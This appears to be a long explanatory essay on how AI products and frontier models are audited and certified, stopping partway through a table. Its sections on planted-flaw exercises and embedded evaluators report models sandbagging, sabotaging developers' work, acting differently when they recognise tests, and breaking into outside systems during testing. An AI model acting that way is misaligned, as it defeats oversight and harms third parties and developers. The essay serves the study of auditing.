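In 2019 the face recognition company Clearview AI gave police departments a report in which an "independent review panel" rated its software 100% accurate. The software searched about 2.8 billion photographs collected from the internet for matches to a picture of a stranger that police uploaded. The panel members were Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of New York State; Aaron Renn, a writer on cities; and Nicholas Cassimatis, an AI entrepreneur and former professor of cognitive science. Cassimatis had a technical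 background, but none of the three was known for work on testing face recognition.

The panel searched for 834 members of Congress and the California and Texas legislatures, and reported a correct match for every one. It described this as the method the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used in 2018 to test Amazon's software. The ACLU had compared members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested.

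The ACLU's test measured false matches, since none of the politicians belonged among its mugshots. Clearview's database held pictures of politicians from all over the web, so every search in its test had a correct match to find. With no misses in 834 searches, the panel could be 95% confident that the software missed fewer than about 0.4% of people as widely photographed as a legislator. But the panel did not test how often the software would name an innocent person when the suspect was not in the database, which is the error most likely to lead to a wrongful arrest. It also used clear portraits, whereas police often have a blurred frame from a security camera.

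A specialist in testing would probably have asked at once for searches that had no correct match. Police officers who read the report saw a judge's name and a perfect score, and had little reason to ask for such searches. The problem became widely known in February 2020, when BuzzFeed News covered the report and the ACLU objected to the comparison with its own work.

Clearview entered the government's face recognition tests in 2021 and scored among the leading companies. Its software may therefore have been quite good in 2019 too, but the panel's report was poor evidence of that.

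### Procedures mistaken for performance

In September 2013, the US retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard, which sets requirements for protecting card data, including restricting access and monitoring networks. Within about two months, attackers had put malicious software on Target's tills, and they went on to steal some 40 million card numbers. Gregg Steinhafel, then chief executive, pointed to the certification when he discussed the breach.

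Target had a working monitoring system. In a 2014 reconstruction of the attack, staff of the US Senate's commerce committee wrote that the company's security software raised alerts that employees apparently failed to act on. Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice. An assessor who confirmed in September that Target monitored its network would have been right, but could not have known how its staff would respond to a real attack in November.

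In 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may well be true, since a thorough investigation after a theft will usually find some requirement that the company neglected. But if every breach is taken to show that the company was not compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the certificate.

AI management certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, can be misread in the same way. A buyer who sees "certified" next to the name of a diagnostic tool may conclude that the tool is accurate, although the certifier examined how the company assigns responsibility and reviews risks. The auditor's procedures may also be out of date. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) warns that an auditor who works through a checklist can overlook a change such as the introduction of AI. KPMG sells more thorough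 audits and so has an interest in this warning, but the risk is plausible. If a company adds a chatbot to its product, an auditor who uses last year's list of controls may not examine it.

### A narrow audit with a broad headline

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded interviews. Campaigners had criticised the company for analysing applicants' faces, and it commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

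The audit covered one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and wrote in Fast Company that it did not support a conclusion about HireVue's assessments in general. He noted that the auditors had not examined facial analysis or predictions of employee performance, the features that had drawn the criticism. HireVue had by then stopped using facial analysis in new assessments, so there was a reasonable case for leaving it out. But a job applicant who read only the announcement would not have known how narrow the audit was, and anyone who wanted the full document had to accept HireVue's conditions first.

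Nobody disputes that ORCAA did the work, which distinguishes this case from the allegations against Delve. An auditor can write an accurate report on a narrow question, and the client can then quote its most general sentence. The auditor could limit the damage by reserving the right to approve any public summary, or by stating what the audit excluded in the same sentence as the conclusion.

Two companies can put the same SOC 2 logo on their websites even if one had only its security controls examined and the other was examined on all five subjects a SOC 2 report can cover. Pawlicki objects to such badges because they imply that every company has done the same things.

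### What can be said for cheap claims

A start-up with four employees cannot pay for a deep audit of everything it sells. DeepDelver's company paid Delve $6,000 for a package that included SOC 2, down from an opening price of $15,000, and hoped the process would at least help it reach customers. Companies that sell SOC 2 software argue that they make the examination affordable for more firms. The accountants who criticise them partly agree, because software can collect evidence directly from a client's systems and replace dozens of screenshots.

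Even a modest examination can be useful, because a company that has to list its controls may notice that nobody is responsible for one of them. Workplace Privacy Report says that SOC reports are valuable when accountants do them properly. It says the practices alleged at Delve are probably not the norm, but acknowledges that nobody can tell how widespread they are. KPMG reports that financial auditors increasingly decline to rely on poor SOC 1 reports, which cover controls that affect a client's accounts.

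A specific claim also gives the authorities something to test. If Workado had promised only "powerful detection", the FTC would have had no 98% claim to compare with the 53% result. Penalties can be severe when investors lose money. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping company Nate. They allege that he raised about $42 million with false statements about its AI, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025).

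However, punishment is a weak deterrent against ordinary false product claims. IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces paid no fines. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of one of its orders, but a company that has never been under an order risks little by publishing its first false figure. Punishment also depends on someone noticing the false claim. The claims about Delve came out because of a misplaced spreadsheet, and the FTC could check IntelliVision's ranking because the government already ran a suitable test. Most AI products have no such public test.

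An assurance claim that takes little effort to make is useful when the stakes are low, or when it helps a buyer decide which companies to examine more closely. It is a poor basis for deciding whether software should write to patients.

### Reading a vendor's claim

Suppose a fictional company, Marlow Notes, offers hospitals a program that drafts discharge letters, the summaries that patients take home to their family doctors. Its website describes the program as "99.4% accurate," "independently validated" and "SOC 2 certified." A hospital considering the program should ask who ran the tests, what they tested, which version and whose data they used, what failed, what they excluded, and whether anyone can repeat the tests.

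Marlow replies that reviewers read 500 letters and found errors in three, which gives an accuracy of 99.4%. They counted a wrong diagnosis, drug or dose as an error, but not a missing one. A letter that left out a patient's allergy to penicillin would have passed. The hospital now knows that "accurate" means "free of certain false statements" and that it has no figure for omissions.

The reviewers worked on version 2 in March. The hospital would get version 4, which uses a different language model. Marlow may have good reasons to think the new model is better, but the 99.4% figure does not apply to it until somebody repeats the test.

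"Independently validated" here means that Marlow paid two doctors it does not employ to read the discharge letters. They know what a good discharge letter looks like, which is the most relevant expertise here. But they knew that the letters came from Marlow's program, and each read a different half, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed. The hospital should ask for a sample that both doctors read separately, mixed with letters written by people.

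The records came from a hospital that had helped Marlow develop the program, and some of the hospital's older letters were in the training data. The program may have learned only that hospital's habits. A buyer that uses different abbreviations, or has more patients who are elderly or speak little English, should expect a higher error rate, though nobody can say how much higher.

One of the three errors was a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner. The hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, so an error rate of 0.6% would mean about 120 faulty letters. Three errors in 500 are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1.5%, or some 300 faulty letters a year. The danger depends on whether a doctor reads each draft before it goes out, and on how carefully that doctor still reads after two hundred drafts.

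Marlow started with 560 patients, not 500, and left out 60 because the program had failed to finish their letters. Most of those 60 had long stays and many drugs. If they count as failures, the program produced an acceptable letter for 497 of the 560 patients, or 89%. Mistakes are also most likely to matter for the excluded patients.

The SOC 2 report covers only security, so it is relevant to whether patients' records might leak but not to whether the letters are correct. The hospital's security staff should read it and check that the tests fit Marlow's systems and that the accountant who signed it is licensed.

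Marlow can't release the 560 records because they belong to patients. But it can let the hospital run version 4 on 300 of its own recent discharges, including the long and complicated ones, and have the hospital's doctors check the letters against the charts. If Marlow refuses, the hospital should ask why. If the doctors find no serious errors or omissions, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1% for that version and similar patients.

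## Tests, repeat checks and planted flaws as sources of ground truth

A hospital that tries Marlow's program on 300 of its own patients can judge the letters by comparing them with the patients' charts. Most people who buy or audit AI have no comparable records. Someone else has to establish the right answers for them, and usually has to withhold those answers from the developer and the auditor until both have finished their work.

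### Hidden photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs against known answers. Developers send it compiled programs, which it can run but not read, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*. NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen. In some tests a program must decide whether two photographs show the same person, and in others it must search a database for someone who may not be in it. The photographs come from official records such as mugshots and border crossings, so NIST knows who is in each one and can count both misses and false matches. It publishes the results under the developers' names.

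In 2019 the main collection held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. NIST can measure very rare errors with a collection this large because a program can compare each photograph with millions of others, so a false match that happens once in a million comparisons will still turn up many times. An auditor of a billing agent cannot multiply tests this way, because each one requires a new conversation.

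By February 2023 NIST had evaluated more than 300 search algorithms from over 100 developers, and the best correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a mugshot test with 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The software has improved since. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) describes searches for Grother's own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 could find it from a photograph with the face turned 60 degrees to the side, and by 2026 algorithms could find it from a photograph in full profile.

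Accuracy still depends heavily on who is in the picture. One algorithm in Grother's talk failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose reference photograph was taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. Another algorithm, at a fixed setting, mistook one young man for another about once in 24,000 comparisons in one region of the world and once in 1,550 in another region. A police force therefore needs the results for people and photographs like those it handles, which may be much worse than the headline figure.

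NIST's ground truth also contains mistakes. NIST (2021) reported a correction for unsuitable images, which were mostly profile views but also included tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. The correction lowered the measured miss rate of every algorithm. Grother also mentions official records that list one person under two identities. If an algorithm correctly matches the two photographs, the match is scored as false.

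NIST tests only the algorithm, but an arrest also depends on the camera, the database and the officer who looks at the results. If police set the software to return eight candidates and the suspect is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and only the officer can prevent a mistake. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

Grother states in his slides that the benchmarks are not certification, but companies use them to sell their products. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved "top performance". In January, Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that an Entrust algorithm had risen from 289th to 178th place in one category. A buyer can look up both claims and see which algorithms ranked above Entrust's, whereas nobody could check the report by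 Clearview's panel in this way.

### Repeat measurements in Gujarat

In a back-check, someone else repeats part of an audit to see whether the first result holds. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested back-checks with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

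The researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new system with four changes. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings, with the most accurate half receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

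Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in chimney smoke, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

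Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%. The researchers could rule out that the better pay had simply attracted better auditors, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, since those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

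Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. When accuracy-linked pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, against a falling trend, with no such jump at the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed in the same season. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. There is no separate evidence on random assignment or central payment. Duflo and her colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because back-checks alone would do little if a plant could still choose an auditor known to be lenient.

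A regulator doesn't need many back-checks. If an auditor falsely passes 29% of readings, ten randomly chosen back-checks have a 97% chance of including at least one false reading. But a single mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, so the regulator has to look for a pattern. AI audits could be easier to check. If the developer keeps the audited version, a second tester can run the same conversations on the same model, and honest results will differ only because of randomness in the model's answers.

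Back-checks are good at exposing auditors who skip the work or misreport it, as DeepDelver alleges happened with Delve's reports. They show much less about whether the same work, done honestly, would find a serious fault, because a second tester who repeats the same test has the same blind spots.

### Flaws that researchers planted

Researchers can plant a fault to test whether an audit can detect it. In several exercises in 2025 and 2026, they built hidden problems into AI models and had people or AI agents search for them.

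Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that looked for ten planted behaviours and produced transcripts for a person to review. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a team received five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher had two hours and an agent's help to identify which of five models would sabotage the company's work. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran an agent many times on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

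| Exercise | Planted problems found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, agent with human review | 7 of 10 | Not given |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with basic chat tools | 35.5% of attempts | No sound models included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts | No sound models included |

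The sandbagging exercise is the most worrying of these. The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first round and classified only one of five models correctly. With stronger methods in a second round they got two right, still slightly fewer than expected from tossing a coin. The sabotage exercise went much better, but its three saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Even so, the agent alone identified only one of them. The evidence against the other two got lost when the agent summarized thousands of transcripts, and the researcher found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

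In AuditBench, success also depended on which fault was planted. With basic chat tools, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17. When the researchers gave it transcripts from another auditing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. An auditor who quotes a single detection rate may therefore be hiding large differences. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right.

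Most of these exercises are too small to measure a detection rate with any precision. Anthropic's agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but its true detection rate, d, could be well above or below 70%. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval is to find the lowest and highest rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. At the lower limit, an auditor would have only a 2.5% chance of finding seven or more:

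Σ (k = 7 to 10) C(10, k) dᵏ(1 − d)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k behaviours out of ten. Solving the equation gives d as about 35%. At the upper limit, about 93%, the auditor would have a 2.5% chance of finding seven or fewer. For three out of three, the same method gives an interval from 29% to 100%.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on a certificate. If 20% of systems are unsafe and the false alarm rate is 5%, a detection rate of 35% would leave about 15% of certified systems unsafe, while a rate of 93% would leave about 2%. Finding 70 out of 100 faults would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%. Preparing that many different faults would take a lot of work, though the 56 AuditBench models are publicly available.

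The interval is also based on the assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Anthropic acknowledges that artificial behaviours may not represent those in real models, and nobody has a list of real hidden faults to compare them with. Participants in an exercise also know there is probably something to find, and may search harder than they would in a routine audit for a client. Once a set of test models is public, auditors can practise on it, and their results no longer show how well they would do on a new set.

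### What happened to the patients

Ground truth can also come from comparing a system's predictions with what later happens. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A hospital can check the warnings against its own records of who had sepsis.

Researchers often summarise the performance of such a model with a number called the AUROC. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first model, from studies at three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert setting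 they examined, it missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

Later studies mostly matched the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. But results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's own figures may have been accurate for the three sites it used, but they would have overstated how well the model worked at hospitals at the low end of the range.

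Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, found it clearly better, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But it sent staff a lot of warnings, and many were false alarms. Even a good model can produce many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. Suppose five patients in 100 develop sepsis, and the model flags four of them along with 14 of the other 95. Only four of its 18 warnings are right. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

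Outcomes are not always clear ground truth. Hospitals may define sepsis differently, and a warning can come too late to be useful, after doctors have begun treatment. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the records will show a false alarm.

Outside researchers could check the model because sepsis is common and hospitals record it. A hospital with 20,000 stays a year and sepsis in 5% of them has 1,000 cases to check the model against. But the researchers needed access to the records, and their check came after hospitals had started to rely on the model. Neither a patient nor a doctor on one ward could have seen that the model missed most cases.

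### Government tests that outsiders cannot use

The US government also tests frontier AI models, and private auditors could compare their own results with the government's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports having done more than 40 evaluations, but it has left much of the method and many of the results unpublished.

The wider federal review of new models is also secret. An executive order of June 2026 allows officials to classify the process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration agreed a voluntary review framework with leading companies in August but did not plan to publish it. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that even "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" had no clear definitions.

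Suppose a private auditor reports that a model can't help with a serious cyberattack, and CAISI has found that it can. If CAISI published its finding, everyone could see that the auditor had missed something. With a few dozen such comparisons, readers could estimate a rough detection rate. At present the two results may never be compared, and if CAISI made the mistake, nobody outside can discover that either.

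There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Detailed results on cyberattacks or biological weapons might help an attacker, and developers could train their models on published questions. But NIST keeps its photographs hidden and still publishes its methods and each algorithm's error rates. CAISI could probably do the same for many subjects.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) proposes a public set of tests alongside the classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and the origin of synthetic material. Taylor helped establish the federal AI testing effort and now heads Axiomatic AI, which develops AI with trustworthy outputs and might benefit from such a scheme. Taylor points out that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public and that people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is limited because a test can stop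 working once developers know the questions, while good encryption is designed to withstand an attacker who knows the method.

Government testers can publish awkward results when they choose to. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some of the activity took place on the software platform GitHub, which confirmed that this activity had broken its terms, so readers did not have to rely on the institute's account alone.

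### Leaks, test recognition and rare harms

All of these methods become less reliable if the developer has seen the test. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68%, and no one could tell from the score that eight points came from memory. NIST avoids this by running the developers' programs itself, and in 2021 it accepted only one submission per developer every four months, which made it hard to tune a program to the hidden photographs by trial and error.

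Frontier AI companies rarely hand their models over in this way. An outside tester usually sends questions to the developer's own computers, so the developer can read them after the first use. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, but the tester would struggle to prove a breach. Writing new questions for each audit is safer, but it costs more and makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

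A model may also recognise a test that it has never seen. Taylor and colleagues note that frontier models can already behave differently under evaluation. Treutlein and colleagues published a transcript in which one saboteur reasoned that refusing an unauthorised request might build trust if the request was a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a back-check will reproduce the good behaviour and appear to confirm the audit. Planted-flaw exercises have not settled how well auditors cope with this, and Treutlein and colleagues list models that can recognise tests among the cases they have not yet tried.

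Measuring a system in ordinary use can show whether it behaves differently in tests. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by attaching instruments to cars on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work.

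There may be no real events to learn from for the rarest harms, such as a pandemic that a certified model helped to start. Testers can then only measure something earlier in the chain of events, such as whether a model gives correct instructions for one difficult laboratory step. They can establish the right answer with experts or an experiment. Auditors must still judge how much the step adds to the chance of a pandemic, so two auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about the danger.

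### Who should supply the right answers

Some claims come with evidence that shows whether they are true. Jake Taylor gives the example of an OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied proofs that anyone can check by computer in minutes. A buyer of such a proof doesn't need to know the auditor's detection rate. Most claims about AI are harder to check, and there are three main views on where private certifiers should get ground truth for checking their own accuracy.

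One view is that a public body must provide the ground truth. This is most convincing when the right answers are expensive to collect or dangerous to share, and when a failure would mostly hurt people who had no part in the purchase. Face recognition is a good example, because NIST can use millions of official photographs that private evaluators could not easily obtain, and the person whom police wrongly arrest is not the customer. Another is testing whether AI helps with weapons, since a government can hold secret material and has no product to sell. But a public body can be slow, come under political pressure and make mistakes, and it cannot write a test for every billing agent. It also has to publish enough for others to use, which CAISI so far has not done.

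The second view is that competing private evaluators can build the reference. This is plausible where failures are common and test cases are easy to create. For a billing agent, an evaluator can invent 1,000 patients, put their records in a copy of the system and count how many of the records leak. Another evaluator can do the same with different patients, and a customer can compare the results. Private researchers have also done much of the work on planted flaws, and AuditBench is free to use.

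The Gujarat case is a strong argument against leaving this to competition alone. Auditors there competed hard and produced cheap audits with false readings, because the plants that paid for them did not want the truth. Evaluators are likely to build good references only if their customers want to know about faults, or if someone else checks the results. Evaluators should also not set their own tests, because one that plants the flaws it looks for can make its detection rate as high as it likes. Rivals or customers would have to prepare the models instead. Taylor makes a related objection to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies, arguing that it would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

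The third view is that no special reference is needed, because bad certificates will eventually cost somebody money. Losses are a sufficient check when they are frequent, easy to trace and borne by someone who can change supplier. If an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets one in 200 wrong, the company will find about 50 errors in its accounts every month and can soon tell whether the certificate was reliable. An insurer with many such clients would notice even sooner.

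It works badly when the loss falls on someone else or leaves no clear trace. A hospital's accounts do not show that a sepsis model failed to warn about a patient who died, so it took researchers to discover how many cases Epic's first model missed. Even a company that suffers harm directly may not know the cause. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face spotted and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI worked out that one of its own tests was responsible, according to Taylor. A smaller company might not have noticed the break-in at all. Where one failure could be catastrophic, the first loss would come too late to be a useful check on the auditor.

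Private tests and financial losses may be enough to check many ordinary business claims, provided that the customer bears the loss from a bad result. Claims about biometric accuracy, dangerous capabilities and harm to third parties need a reference that neither the developer nor the certifier controls, and a public body is usually best placed to maintain it. That body could leave the audits to private auditors and send them unpublished models from a stock it keeps, some sound and some with planted flaws, without saying which are which.

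The hardest claim to certify is that a model has no hidden aims. A public body could measure how often an auditor finds planted aims, but it would know no better than anyone else which real ones exist. An auditor who has found 18 of 20 planted aims can put that figure on the certificate, along with the kinds of aim planted, but the reader will still have to guess how much a real hidden aim would resemble them.

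## What outside experts need to see inside AI companies

An auditor who searches a model for hidden aims can examine only what the developer agrees to show. Most outside auditors have had only the public product and some public documents. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such access is too limited for a serious audit. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed, on quite different terms, to let outside evaluators work on site with internal models and records.

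### Kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, sends queries to a model and reads the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it works on an answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

An auditor who can only query a model can prove that it has a fault with a single transcript, such as one in which a billing agent reveals a stranger's records. Proving that a fault is absent is much harder, because the auditor has to search for a harmful answer by trial and error. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely.

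Access to the weights also helps auditors test whether a model could answer questions it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 questions about making a toxin. It may lack the knowledge to answer them, or it may contain that knowledge and still refuse. The auditor can retrain a copy on harmless examples until it stops refusing, and then ask again. If the answers are correct, the original model already contained the knowledge. If they are wrong, that is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than the 1,000 refusals were, though the retraining may have failed.

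The table divides the company's surroundings more finely than Casper and colleagues do.

| What the auditor can see | A claim this can settle | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | The model will explain how to make a certain toxin | No prompt could get the model to explain it |
| Weights and internal activity | The model has an ability that it normally refuses to use | Staff use this same version inside the company |
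| Training records | The training data included the questions in a public test | The finished model will treat customers well |
| Security arrangements | A tester posing as a rogue model can get past the monitors | A real model would try to |
| Staff | Engineers know of a system that the monitors do not cover | How often the model misbehaves |
| Records of decisions | A manager approved the release before the safety tests ended | The release was safe |

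Outside experts need several kinds of access at once to check many important claims. At OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research will look for "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. Apollo needs the training data and records to judge whether training encouraged subversion. It needs the models, and enough computing power to attack them, to judge whether hard tests can provoke it. Logs of OpenAI's own use of its models should show whether any model has already tried it, and Apollo must study the monitoring system to judge whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

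### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote, few models reasoned at length in text before answering. Evaluators now ask for the raw chain of thought, the unedited text of this reasoning, which companies often hide from customers. It can reveal a plan that does not appear in the final answer, but it cannot fully replace access to the model's internals, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

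Developers now also use unreleased models to work on their own systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises giving outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, might do its worst damage inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's controls, which testing the model does not reveal, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument. The behaviour behind the break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

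Access had begun to widen before that incident. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the models' raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditors checked themselves and how much they relied on information from the company.

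| Level | Access and duration | What auditors still take on trust | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of what the company tells them | Feasible; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
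| AAL-3 | Direct checks of every material part of the safety case, with monitoring for years | That the company is not staging a serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | Very little; auditors can rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, because a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, a company that replaces its monitoring system could no longer cite last month's audit opinion on the old one.

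The top level is out of reach because a dishonest company could keep a secret training run out of the logs that an auditor reads. To rule this out, the auditor would need to account for what all the company's computers were doing, without exposing the other secrets on them. How to do this is still a research problem.

People from METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper. All three organisations do this kind of work, so they stand to benefit if deep audits become normal. The levels are still useful, because a reader who knows the level at least knows which of the company's statements nobody checked.

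### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The company's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

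METR staff had already been working at Anthropic on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

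METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. An outsider could estimate the rate of improvement from published test scores, but would have little basis for estimating AI's contribution without the company's data on how its staff use AI.

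The team could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

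That closeness affected METR's judgement of the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

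### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the agreements that followed on 16 November, which are narrower than this. The table compares them with METR's position at Anthropic.

| Host and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Limits on publication |
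|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks from models and the company's safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
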